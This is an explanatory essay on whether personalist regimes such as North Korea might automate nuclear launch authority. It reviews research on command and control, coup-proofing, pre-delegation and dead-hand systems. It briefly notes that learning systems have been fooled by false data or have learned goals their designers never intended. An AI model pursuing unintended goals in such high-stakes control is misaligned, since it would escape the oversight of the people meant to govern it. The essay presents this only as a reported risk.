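# Would Personalist Regimes Hand Nuclear Launch Authority to Machines?

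## What is a personalist regime, and what would it mean to let a machine launch?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules and equipment a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use. Any state with such weapons has to decide who may order a launch, and what its forces should do if that person dies or loses contact with them. The problem is hardest where one man rules personally. If he alone can order retaliation, an enemy may avoid it by killing him before he gives the order. He could authorize others in advance, but the military officers best placed to fire his missiles are also best placed to overthrow him. One possible solution is to give part of the job to a machine.

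North Korea is the clearest current case. Its law puts the country's nuclear forces under Kim Jong Un's sole command, and his hold on the rest of the state has tightened. In May 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Unification released the North's latest constitution, and *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh 2026) describes the changes. The text now lists Kim's office before the parliament, which can no longer recall him. He can veto the parliament's laws and, between its sessions, dismiss its chairman and the premier.

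Suppose a strike kills Kim in the first minutes of a war. His missile crews might survive with working weapons but have nobody left whose order they would accept. Strategists call this a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders, or cut their links to the forces, before they can order retaliation. Kim could guard against it by telling a few generals now that they may fire if he dies. This is pre-delegation, permission given in advance for others to launch if stated conditions are met. But it would also give those generals, while he is still alive, a share in the power he has kept most closely to himself.

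### Personalist rule

The usual definition of a personalist regime comes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) summarises her definition as a regime in which one individual dominates the whole state, policy is mainly at his discretion, and the army and any ruling party have lost almost all independent power. Such a state can still have a large and capable bureaucracy, as Stalin's Soviet Union did.

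Other dictatorships constrain the ruler. In a party-based regime, officials rise partly through merit and seniority, the army stays fairly professional, and senior figures can join together to remove a leader, as they did Khrushchev in 1964. In a military regime, the officer corps keeps its hierarchy and normal promotions, and other commanders can credibly threaten the ruler with a coup. Many such regimes also have term limits or a regular turnover of rulers.

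Personalism is a matter of degree, and it can change while the regime stays formally the same. Geddes originally classified Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China as single-party regimes. Way and Weeks built an index from eight of her questions about the leader's personal power. It classifies Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators, but not Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who later led the same parties.

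Song and Wright score every dictatorship for each year from 1946 to 2010 in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*. Their ten items cover how the regime picks its leaders, how far the leader controls the party, and how far he controls the armed forces. One item is whether the party's executive committee merely approves the leader's decisions, and another is whether he imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. Most of the items record events, and a purge early in a ruler's tenure counts for the rest of it, so a high score is better evidence of what he once did to his officers than of how much he fears them now.

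On this measure, North Korea's score rises through the 1950s and 1960s and then stays high. Kim Il Sung subdued the army first. By December 1950 he had removed Mu Chong, the leading general of a rival faction, and by the middle of the decade he controlled the security services himself. By 1968 the ruling party simply approved his decisions. Personal power in China rose and fell with Mao, and in Vietnam it never exceeded the average for all dictatorships.

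Several datasets classify North Korea as a civilian one-party state, while others, including Geddes's later work, classify it as a hybrid of party and personalist rule. Song and Wright's data end a year before Kim Jong Un inherited power, so the case for calling his own rule personalist rests on later evidence such as the new constitution.

The category may now include states with much larger arsenals. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* reports that researchers also count Russia, Belarus and China as personalist dictatorships. Including Russia and China would bring the group to three of the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

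In an ISSF roundtable reviewing Weeks's book about dictatorships, Downes objected that her regime types pay too little attention to how relations between rulers and soldiers vary, citing Imperial Japan, Wilhelmine Germany and Nasser's Egypt. This matters for nuclear command because a ruler's fear of his own officers would make a machine attractive to him, and that fear may differ widely between regimes of the same type.

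### Coup-proofing and the appeal of the bomb

That fear is well founded, since most dictators who lose power lose it to regime insiders or their own security forces, as Way and Weeks note from earlier research. Coup-proofing refers to the measures a ruler takes to stop the armed forces from overthrowing him. He may set up overlapping military and paramilitary forces to watch one another, give sensitive posts to relatives, promote men too obscure to threaten him, or reorganise institutions before anyone in them can build a following. In 1955 North Korea created the Pyongyang Defense Command outside the normal chain of command, which Song and Wright interpret as a counterweight to the regular army.

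All this weakens a regime's military. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even between his senior officers, so tightly that Iraqi commanders could barely plan, coordinate units or hold basic exercises. Such an army is poorly suited to a retaliatory strike, which needs officers who can communicate and act quickly when they lose contact with the capital.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this describes North Korea today. Personalist dictatorships typically suffer frequent coups, but *Personalist Dictatorship and Political Roles of the Military in North Korea* treats the country as an outlier because the army has been the backbone of Kim family rule for three generations. The long record without a successful coup could equally reflect loyalty or fear among officers.

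Way and Weeks argue that the weakness of coup-proofed armies helps explain why personalist rulers want nuclear weapons. A strong conventional army needs capable generals with real authority, who may turn on the ruler. A nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, and the finished weapon deters foreign intervention. A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or the sanctions that follow.

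*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, made this argument against a run of studies that had found little or no effect of regime type. Those studies had mostly compared democracies with all dictatorships together. The estimates here come from the 2012 draft, which covers countries year by year from 1946 to 2009 and uses two rival sets of dates for nuclear programmes. With one set, personalist regimes were pursuing a nuclear weapon in 5.4 per cent of their years, against 2.7 per cent for all other regimes. With the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent.

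They then adjusted for other influences. Personalist rulers get into more conflicts, so controlling for past conflict would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Instead, they used the number of a country's land borders as a stand-in for external danger, since rulers don't choose their neighbours. When they limited the analysis to countries with economies big enough for a programme to be plausible, and also controlled for military capability and income, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing the bomb were about five times those of other regimes on one set of dates and about six times on the other. The result held when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

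A personalist regime could also score highly by being slow, spending decades on a project that a better-run state would finish. So Way and Weeks separately estimated the chance of starting a programme in a given year, and found that personalist regimes were between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely to start one. With only 15 or 17 starts in the data, those estimates are much less certain, and some fall short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

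This literature warrants some scepticism. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, discuss a re-analysis by Mark Bell, who applied newer statistical methods to its explanations and found no variable that consistently explained or predicted the spread of nuclear weapons. They largely agree with him that the quantitative findings are tentative. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, notes that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

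Way and Weeks's study has a plainer limit on the question of machine launch. It drops a country from its main data once the country acquires a weapon, which is when somebody has to decide who can fire it. The study offers evidence about why such rulers want an arsenal but leaves open how they would run one. Their argument does suggest where the trouble would start, because the scientists who made the bomb so convenient must at some point hand it to soldiers, which brings back the ruler's problem with officers.

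### Always and never

Every nuclear state faces a version of this problem. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, describes the always/never dilemma: nuclear weapons should always launch when properly ordered, and never otherwise. A decapitation strike threatens the "always" half, while accidents and unauthorised use threaten the "never" half. Measures that protect against one kind of failure tend to make the other more likely. Keeping weapons assembled lets a state respond quickly, but removes barriers to an accident or a rogue launch. Keeping them in pieces makes a rogue launch harder, but also makes it easier for an enemy to disarm the state.

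In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add that civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than any other weapons. Their history of American pre-delegation shows how these aims conflict. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to obtain his decision, and up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's. A plan under Lyndon Johnson called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or could not be found. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended tailoring the response to one country or the other.

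For this arrangement to survive the loss of every link to the president, a commander must already hold everything required to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that he can therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him, so the arrangement depends on his integrity. The risk was real even in the United States. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they took off. American presidents accepted that risk, but they had little reason to fear that LeMay would use the weapons to take over the government. A personalist ruler has to consider both an unauthorised launch and a coup.

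LeMay's case also shows why launch authority, the right to order a strike, needs to be distinguished from launch ability, the physical means to carry one out. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) describes how Pakistan would likely handle its short-range Nasr missiles in a war with India. Batteries moved towards the front would nominally still need an order from the national leadership, but they might carry few or no devices that physically prevented the crew from firing, which would leave the crew able to launch without authority. Coded locks on warheads keep authority and ability together, since a crew without the code cannot readily use the weapon. The two can also separate the other way, as when a ruler in a bunker has full authority but cannot launch because his cables have been cut.

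The literature describes three main patterns of control, which differ in when a state passes down the ability to launch. This happens late in a crisis under assertive control, early in a crisis under conditional control, and in peacetime under delegative control. Arceneaux and Narang both hold that every state must eventually pass it down, and Arceneaux's reason is that soldiers have to deliver the weapons. A machine able to launch would put that premise in doubt because the last step would no longer need an officer, though people would still have to maintain the missiles and fit the warheads.

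### Four levels of machine involvement

"Letting a machine launch" can mean several different things. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes automation that helps a launch order get through damaged communications from automation of the launch procedure. It also distinguishes older systems that follow written rules from newer ones that learn from data. Adding pre-delegation to these distinctions gives four levels.

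| Level | What the machine does | Who decides to launch when the moment comes |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed order | Carries the leader's order to the forces | The leader |
| Released authority | Detects an attack and a loss of contact, then passes launch authority to officers | The officers |
| Rule-based launch | Launches when events match conditions written in advance | Nobody |
| Machine-judged launch | Interprets the situation, then launches or holds back | An AI system |

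If a machine only relays a launch order, the same person still decides whether to launch. Such a relay helps a ruler whose communication cables are vulnerable, provided he is still alive to give the order.

Released authority is pre-delegation in which a machine holds the permission to launch until it is needed. This appeals to a ruler who fears his generals, because they have no authority to misuse in peacetime. The machine may also have to give crews the ability to launch, for instance by releasing the codes, since permission is no use if their weapons are locked. People still decide whether to launch, although they might have little to go on besides the machine's finding that an attack had happened and the leader was gone. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of surrendering one's own judgement to a system, and officers in that position would be very prone to it.

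Only rule-based launch and machine-judged launch remove the human decision at the time of launch. The common phrase "dead hand" also covers systems that keep it, because it refers to any system that prepares, permits or carries out retaliation once it detects an attack and loses contact with the leadership. By most accounts, the best-known example, the Soviet Perimeter system, left the final step to duty officers.

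In a rule-based launch, the ruler has in effect decided beforehand. He approves the conditions, say nuclear explosions on his territory combined with a set period of silence from his headquarters, and the system applies them. It will apply them even in a situation he never imagined, and Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems often perform poorly in novel or unpredictable settings. A machine-judged launch might cope better with the unforeseen, since nobody has to list every case in advance, but the ruler would be approving a system whose behaviour nobody had fully written down. Horowitz and colleagues point to learning systems that were fooled by false data and to others that learned something their designers never intended. With a rule-based system, a nervous ruler can at least read the list of conditions and strike out the ones he dislikes.

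## How do nuclear states decide who is able to launch?

Other nuclear states have had to decide which soldiers will hold weapons they can fire, and when they will get them. A ruler who considers using a machine wants to avoid that choice. Political scientists have spent three decades trying to explain why states choose differently. The most developed theory predicts that North Korea's Kim Jong Un keeps the ability to launch to himself in peacetime and would pass it to his commanders early in a crisis. That may well be right, but the theory is based heavily on the example of Pakistan, where the army controls the weapons, and it leaves out the possibility that Kim would rely on something other than an officer, such as a machine.

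### Two pressures in opposite directions

Later work on this question builds on Peter Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so Feaver worked by deduction, drawing mostly on the American experience. He placed states on a range from assertive, where political leaders hold the weapons and make the launch decision, to delegative, where commanders in the field do. His definitions did not yet take timing into account.

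Feaver argued that two things push a state towards one type or the other. The first is time-urgency, or how strongly a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. A state with few warheads, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy may lose its arsenal before an order can reach the crews, so time-urgency favours delegation. The second is the relationship between leaders and soldiers. Leaders who trust their officers can risk handing over the weapons, while those who don't will keep control, partly to stop rivals from exploiting the bomb's political value.

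Both pressures are strong in a small, threatened state whose ruler fears a coup, and Feaver's framework has no rule for deciding between them. Narang later asked, as quoted in Arceneaux's doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), "which variable is determinate and under what circumstances?"

India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which eventually let researchers check Feaver's prediction about leaders and soldiers. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, found the opposite of what Feaver predicted. India gives its officers very little control over nuclear weapons, even though they have never challenged civilian rule. Pakistan has had four military takeovers since independence, but its field commanders can expect to receive usable weapons in a crisis. He argued that an army that intervenes in politics can write the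 procedures it wants.

Pakistan is a poor test of what a fearful ruler does, though, since for most of its nuclear history its rulers have been soldiers. Arceneaux's own account of the programme's early years fits Feaver's argument rather better. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the programme in 1972 and immediately replaced the head of the atomic energy commission with a close friend to keep the army out. That lasted until 1977, when General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him and took over the programme. Bhutto's daughter Benazir became prime minister in 1988 only after agreeing to leave nuclear policy alone.

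Time-urgency was no better an explanation. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, yet it withholds the ability to launch until late in a crisis. Britain gave its bomber force the ability to launch before its leaders feared losing the bombers to a Soviet first strike, and it kept similar arrangements for its submarines after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### From whether to when

Feaver asked whether a state delegates launch authority. Narang replied that every state eventually does, so the question is when. Until then, the leadership restrains its crews with measures such as coded locks or rules that require several people to act together. If it loses contact with the crews while these restraints are in place, nobody can fire, and the force "fails impotent", in Narang's phrase. Once it removes the restraints, the crews can retaliate even if they lose contact, but they can also fire when the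 leadership does not want them to.

Narang classifies states by when they give their forces the ability to launch. During the Cold War, the United States gave much of its force this ability even in peacetime, and Britain still does so with its submarines, because both had great confidence in their crews and procedures. A state might also do this because it expects its communications to fail as soon as fighting starts, and Narang suspects that Pakistan was briefly in that position after its 1998 tests. He puts today's Pakistan and North Korea among the states that give their forces this ability early in a crisis. China, as he described it in 2019, waited until very late. It kept warheads apart from missiles, gave crews the ability to fire only along with the order to fire, and reportedly rehearsed the whole process under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

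The remaining group of states would act in the middle of a war. South Africa planned to show or test one of its six bombs if it was losing, to frighten the United States into helping, and Israel seems to have had a similar idea in 1973. Narang concedes that such a state might never give its military the ability to launch, so his claim that all states delegate is slightly too strong.

In Narang's account, when a leader delegates launch authority depends mostly on how far he trusts his communications to survive. Kim has little reason to trust his. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea at one point relied on its mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam as soon as a crisis began. He concludes that Kim "would almost certainly choose to delegate early". Narang gives little weight to a ruler's fear of his own officers. He raises relations with the military as a possible reason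 for China to delegate late, but doesn't discuss them in the North Korean case, where they might also delay delegation.

### Three controls and three questions

Arceneaux brings that fear back into the analysis. He first describes each system by three kinds of control. Administrative controls determine who can start a launch. Physical controls concern where the weapons and their parts are, and who holds them. Technical controls are locks on the weapons themselves.

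| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative controls | Centralised throughout | Centralised in peacetime, decentralised in a crisis | Decentralised throughout |
| Physical controls | Warheads separate from missiles and dispersed | Parts separate but close together | Weapons assembled and with their crews |
| Technical controls | Extensive locks | Locks, if any, that crews can bypass | Few or none |
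| When the ability to launch passes down | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accident or unauthorised use |

Under assertive control, crews who lose contact with the leadership will probably not fire, which is what an enemy planning a decapitation strike would want.

Under conditional control, a threatened state fits warheads to missiles and puts them under military command. Its leaders may intend this as defence, but the enemy sees preparations for an attack and may strike first. Officers also gain influence over nuclear operations just when the leaders may be trying to calm the crisis. Both happen when everyone's information is poor. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that an opponent can therefore raise the risk of nuclear use merely by approaching such a state's red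 lines. He counts Russia and North Korea among the states with this arrangement.

Arceneaux explains which system a state adopts by asking three questions in a fixed order. That order lets him resolve the clash that Feaver's framework left open.

He first asks whether a nearby enemy has decisively stronger conventional forces and can use them, which a mountain range or a stretch of sea may prevent. An enemy that can invade quickly gives the state a reason to threaten nuclear use against a conventional attack, and the threat is easier to believe if commanders near the front can carry it out. France gave its First Army nuclear missiles during the Cold War for this reason. This pressure comes from the threat of conventional invasion, whereas Feaver's time-urgency came from the fear of a nuclear first strike.

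Next, Arceneaux asks whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protests. He gives three reasons why such threats favour assertive control. Central control of nuclear operations denies rivals resources and independence that they could use against the ruler. It also lets only the regime use the bomb as what Feaver calls a "symbol of governing authority" to rally the groups it depends on. Finally, it makes the weapons safer, which matters most where the people who threaten the regime could also get at the arsenal.

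Arceneaux illustrates the last reason with terrorists in Pakistan. That reason applies more strongly to a ruler who fears a coup, because the men guarding his warheads may be the ones who would overthrow him.

The third question, which matters only if the state has neither problem, is how much autonomy the armed forces have, judged by whether they choose their own senior commanders, shape their own doctrine and have a formal role in advising the government. Military organisations tend to prefer delegative control because it brings them resources and lets them plan without waiting for politicians. They get it where they have enough autonomy. The table below classifies each country as Arceneaux does in his dissertation.

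| Nearby superior enemy | Domestic threat | Military autonomy | Predicted control | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not relevant | Delegative | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Not relevant | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| No | No | Low | Assertive | India, China |

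### How the theory fared

In the dissertation, the theory correctly predicts seven of eight cases, with North Korea excluded for lack of data. The exception is Israel, where the theory predicts delegative control because the army is influential, but civilian leaders appear to keep control of the weapons themselves. In the later article, the theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea.

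These are good scores for three variables. But there are very few cases, and Arceneaux coded them himself, so it matters how easily each prediction could have been wrong.

Britain is a weak test of Arceneaux's theory, which predicts delegative control there whether or not the country faced a nearby superior enemy, because it had no serious domestic threat. Arceneaux decides that it faced no such enemy. By some Cold War estimates the Soviet Union had ten times NATO's conventional strength, but the Channel and the allied armies in Europe stood in the way. The history of the arrangement is better evidence. In 1948 the government asked the chiefs of staff to plan for nuclear weapons. They set up a committee of senior officers only, and the air force soon had custody of every component. When submarines took over the nuclear role in 1969, their crews could fire without a code from London.

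Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard each nuclear-armed submarine, that tells the captain what to do if he cannot reach the political leadership. Arceneaux's dissertation lists the reported options: put the submarine under American command, sail to Australia "if it still exists", strike the attacker's capital, or use his own judgement. The navy's officers resisted outside locks on their weapons, arguing that the country should trust them, but few personalist rulers would trust a captain with such a letter.

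India is a harder test of Arceneaux's theory. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and both still keep troops on the frontier, but Arceneaux judges that the mountains rule out a rapid invasion. If he had counted China as a superior enemy, the theory would have predicted delegative control. That is plainly wrong, because the prime minister's office must separately approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, joining them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. At least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the fissile cores and the defence research organisation held the other components, so the armed forces had only the delivery vehicles.

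India guards against decapitation by naming a successor who can authorise a launch if the prime minister dies. A personalist ruler would find this harder to do, since it gives the successor an interest in his death.

The Indian case also makes it hard to separate two of the theory's variables, domestic threats to the regime and the military's autonomy. Arceneaux records no domestic threat and attributes India's assertive control to the military's low autonomy. Yet Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, told him that politicians wanted central control because they feared that access to nuclear weapons would give officers leverage over civilian authority. If that fear shaped command in a stable democracy with an obedient army, it should matter much more to a ruler whose predecessors or neighbours have faced coups.

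Most of what researchers know about conditional control comes from Pakistan. In peacetime it keeps fissile cores and detonators apart, though analysts think they are at most ten kilometres apart and may not be separated. The weapons' locks need a twelve-digit code, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked for the body that runs the arsenal, has written that the custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch if no orders arrive. He told Arceneaux that India could break through Pakistan's defences within one to two weeks.

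The evidence that Pakistan would delegate early is strong, and it comes from people in a position to know. Arceneaux attributes the tight control in peacetime to the coups, to religious extremism, and to the scandal over A. Q. Khan, the scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The difficulty is his notion of a domestic threat, because the army has been the greatest threat to Pakistan's civilian governments, and the army runs the arsenal. A general who passes the ability to launch to a brigadier keeps it within the army, so he risks an unwanted nuclear launch but hardly risks losing power at home. Narang warns that Pakistan could end up with ten red lines, one for every brigadier with a battery of short-range missiles.

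South Africa under apartheid comes closer to showing the effect of domestic threats alone, because its government faced a severe challenge at home but no neighbor with a stronger army. To use a bomb, the president had to send simultaneous orders to two ministers, who passed codes down separate chains of command. Each bomb was stored in two halves in separate vaults. This is the assertive control the theory predicts, although the president led a party government and was not a personal dictator.

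### Working the tree for North Korea

North Korea faces both a superior enemy nearby and a domestic threat. Arceneaux judges that American and South Korean forces pose an existential conventional threat, and both governments have signalled interest in removing the regime. In 2017, South Korea announced a special "decapitation unit" partly to frighten the North's leaders. The Kim family has also long worried about challenges from inside the country. This combination of threats leads to conditional control, regardless of how much autonomy the military has.

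Direct evidence supports the peacetime half of that prediction. A 2013 North Korean law reserved the final order to use nuclear weapons for the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. The country's missile force, set up as a separate command in 2012, reports straight to him. The Central Military Committee, a party body, probably keeps the warheads, and missile units would collect them only after Kim authorised their release.

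The case for early delegation is weaker. North Korean state media said in 2016 that the weapons must be ready to fire at any moment, and the country's doctrine emphasises striking first. Arceneaux infers that Kim would have to quickly pass down the ability to launch, but that does not really follow. When Kim strikes first, he is alive, in contact with his forces and choosing his moment, so he could keep the ability until he gives the order, much as Narang described China doing. Early delegation would instead let his forces strike back if he were dead or out of contact.

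Arceneaux found no evidence that North Korea puts technical locks on its warheads. If there are none, Kim cannot send armed missiles to hide in the countryside without giving their crews the ability to fire them. He could keep the warheads in storage, but an enemy might destroy them there. Any serious attempt to protect the force in a crisis would therefore tend to lead him to delegate launch authority early, whether or not he wanted to.

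In a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022), Feaver and Arceneaux also judge that North Korea uses conditional control. They test five explanations one at a time instead of using the decision tree. The explanations are nuclear threats, conventional threats, nuclear doctrine, relations between leaders and soldiers, and domestic instability, and each has a mixed record across the eight regional powers. For North Korea, they find that foreign threats and a first-strike doctrine can explain the pressure to delegate, but not why control is so centralized in peacetime, which the Kim family's fear of domestic threats can explain.

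Their agreement adds less support than it might appear to, because the chapter relies largely on the same state media reports and secondary articles as Arceneaux's own work. Those sources all date from 2019 or earlier, so they predate the constitution that South Korea's government released in May 2026. Both authors say secrecy calls for lower confidence, and Arceneaux writes in his dissertation that the North Korean data are insufficient to settle whether his prediction is true. Narang reaches early delegation somewhat more independently, by starting from weak communications, but he too was reasoning about what Kim ought to do.

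The comparison with Pakistan, the only other case in the same row of the table, weakens the prediction more. Pakistan's generals would be giving weapons to their own colleagues, while Kim would be giving them to men his regime has taken care to divide and watch. He might approve a plan for early delegation and then keep postponing it as a crisis grew, hoping the crisis would pass. He would then have assertive control in practice, with all its exposure to decapitation. Fear of officers does not always prevent delegation, however. According to a footnote in Narang and Sagan's volume, Saddam Hussein appears to have authorised the use of chemical weapons in advance in case of a decapitation attack.

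### When the delegate is a person

Under conditional control, the ruler keeps his officers away from usable weapons in peacetime and accepts the danger of giving them access in a crisis. This works only if he recognises the crisis before the first missile lands. If a surprise strike killed Kim, the warheads would still be in storage and nobody would have permission to fetch them.

All of this research assumes that the ability to launch must pass to a soldier, so the ruler can only choose when. A machine that released the ability only after contact was lost, or that launched by itself, would give him other options. Arceneaux's three reasons for holding on to the weapons are that human rivals might gain resources, share in the bomb's prestige or seize a warhead. These reasons apply much less clearly to a computer.

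Narang comes closest to seeing this when he writes that it "would not be irrational" for Kim to arrange very rapid delegation "or institute a dead-hand strategy". He does not say whether the dead hand would launch the missiles or only release them to their crews, and the rest of his discussion of North Korea is about human users. Arceneaux's typology has no obvious place for either version. In peacetime such a system could look like assertive control, with central authority, separate storage and extensive locks. But it would be meant to survive decapitation, which Arceneaux considers the main danger of assertive control. To use it with missiles that could fire at once, the ruler would have to keep warheads fitted in peacetime, which Arceneaux associates with delegative control.

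## Why might a ruler who fears a coup prefer a machine to an officer?

A machine that could launch after the ruler's death, or release the weapons to their crews, would protect his ability to retaliate without adding many people he has to watch.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" can keep control, and that this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or other interference by its military elite. They also argue that states accept more risk when they doubt that their arsenal would survive an attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from automation and has to worry about accidents, but a state that expects to lose its command system early in a war may decide that accidents are the smaller danger. It might then automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on unmanned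 craft that can patrol for longer, or adopt a more automated launch procedure.

The same authors expect cautious bureaucracies to be slow to use newer kinds of AI in nuclear operations. In the United States, some of that caution comes from officers. General Robin Rand, who headed the air force command responsible for nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. If an officer under a personalist ruler dared to argue for keeping people in the launch process, the ruler would notice that he was also arguing for keeping his own access to the weapons.

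In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson names China, North Korea and Pakistan as authoritarian states that might automate their nuclear forces. Their leaders might fear a coup or foreign interference, and automation would let them involve only a small circle of trusted officials. He expects such governments to worry less than democracies about the risks. His reasoning about coups is almost the same as Horowitz and colleagues', so it adds little independent support. His historical example, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, was meant to warn of an American first strike and had nothing to do with coups.

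Pakistan is also an odd example, since its army already runs the arsenal. China fits better, because Johnson sees no evidence that it has pre-delegated launch authority. Automation could therefore look like a way to keep control at the top and still retaliate if the leadership is lost.

Lora Saalman edited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on AI and nuclear risk in East Asia. Speaking about military culture at its launch in Seoul, she said that some countries have "less trust in the human factor" and are less willing to delegate, according to Asia Times. Michiru Nishida, a Japanese foreign ministry official, went further and said that North Korea ultimately wants a dead hand, but Asia Times reported that there was no evidence that Kim was building one.

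The case for the machine is mostly about incentives. A machine cannot plot against the ruler, and it will not refuse to fire after he dies. If it follows a fixed rule, it only carries out an order the ruler gave earlier, so he may not have delegated anything.

### A machine cannot plot

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *Protecting the State* (McMahon 2015) discusses this as the Guardianship Dilemma. Coup-proofing eases the problem but weakens the army. A launch system seems to escape the dilemma because it adds to the state's power to retaliate but has no ambitions and cannot promote relatives or build a following among soldiers.

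A machine still needs people to design it, install its sensors, maintain it and switch it on. A reader responding to Roff's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) considered how a regime might manage such people, using the example of riot-control robots that still needed a lot of human supervision. There could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and the regime could watch them closely through digital records. They could also work from a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators, so the ruler would still need loyal people but fewer of them.

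Automating a nuclear system would also reduce the number of people the ruler depends on. That would be a real gain, but it would make each remaining person more important. A disloyal commander in a dispersed force controls a handful of missiles, while a disloyal engineer at the centre of an automated system might be able to disable all of them. Still, because engineers don't command troops, one who turned against the ruler could disable his deterrent but would struggle to overthrow him.

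Automating nuclear launch would do little to prevent most coups, because plotters need soldiers in the capital and rarely need nuclear weapons. It would, however, stop any officer from threatening to use the weapons, bargaining with them or firing them on his own account. A system that treated the ruler's silence alone as a sign of attack would give him more protection, since generals who planned to arrest him would have to disarm it first or risk starting a nuclear war. He would not have that protection if the system also required nuclear explosions before it launched.

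Fear of a coup may not lead rulers to act. Earlier researchers largely agreed that rulers at greatest risk of a coup do the most to protect themselves against one. Sudduth, in *Coup Risk, Coup-Proofing Strategy, and Leader Survival* (2017), argues the opposite, because officers who can credibly threaten a coup can also deter the ruler from weakening them. Replacing officers in the launch process would take away their status, and probably money, so a ruler at their mercy might not dare. A ruler who had already broken the army's independence, as Kim Il Sung had by the late 1960s, could replace them more safely but would have less need to. If Sudduth is right, the ruler most likely to adopt a launch machine is one who dominates his officers and still doesn't trust them.

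McMahon raises a different difficulty in a chapter with Branislav Slantchev, which presents a mathematical model of a ruler and his army facing a foreign enemy. Officers who overthrow the government have to deal with that enemy themselves, so a more dangerous enemy makes a coup less attractive. When the ruler and his officers agree on how serious the threat is, he can always find some mixture of rewards and restrictions that keeps them loyal, though it sometimes leaves them less able to fight. He can no longer be sure of their loyalty when they know more about the threat than he does, because he may build a strong army against an enemy they know to be weak.

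A ruler in serious danger from abroad has the most reason to fear a decapitation strike but, on this account, the least reason to fear his officers. The two fears that make a machine attractive would therefore seldom peak together, which would weaken the case for automation. McMahon's statistical tests only partly settle the matter because they examine whether disputes between pairs of rival states resumed after coups from 1950 to 2001, and so provide only indirect evidence about officers' loyalty.

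The model also fits a decapitation strike less well than an invasion, because it assumes that the foreign threat outlasts the ruler. A plan to kill Kim threatens him much more than it threatens his generals. If they believed that the enemy would stop once he was gone, they could remove him to end the danger. Foreign pressure could then make a coup more likely, and a launch system that nobody could win over would be more valuable to Kim.

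McMahon also argues that officers with strong political ties to the regime are more willing to stay loyal, so a ruler can restrict them less and trust them with more power. His example is the Iraqi forces in the war with Iran. A ruler with a few such officers could pre-delegate launch authority to them instead of to a machine. They would be unlikely to betray him while he lived, but they might not start a nuclear war on his behalf once he was dead.

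### A machine will not refuse to fire for a dead leader

A personalist ruler secures obedience largely through rewards and punishments, and both end when he dies. An officer who survives him has no punishment to fear from him and no promotion to expect. He may also save his family by not firing, since the enemy would probably respond to a launch by destroying what is left of his country. None of this would affect a system that launched when its conditions were met.

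Asia Times illustrates the danger that even trusted subordinates may disobey with the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister and one of his most trusted lieutenants. In 1945, with Germany losing on every front, Hitler ordered the country's infrastructure destroyed, and Speer worked to undermine the order. Kim might similarly doubt that his subordinates would carry out a desperate order.

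Speer disobeyed Hitler even though Hitler was alive and could have had him shot. A dead ruler cannot punish anyone, so his officers would have even less to fear from him. Speer was also the kind of man to whom a fearful ruler gives sensitive work. If a ruler automates so that only a few trusted agents keep control, one of them could therefore still refuse. To remove that risk, he would have to take people out of the final step.

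The comparison is weak in other respects. Hitler wanted Speer to help ruin his own country, while a missile officer would be striking an enemy who had just killed his leader and perhaps many of his compatriots. Anger and training would both make the officer more likely to fire. The demolitions needed many officials and took time, which gave Speer chances to delay them, whereas a few people could launch a missile in minutes. Speer also did much to shape the story of his defiance after the war, when he had good reason to exaggerate it.

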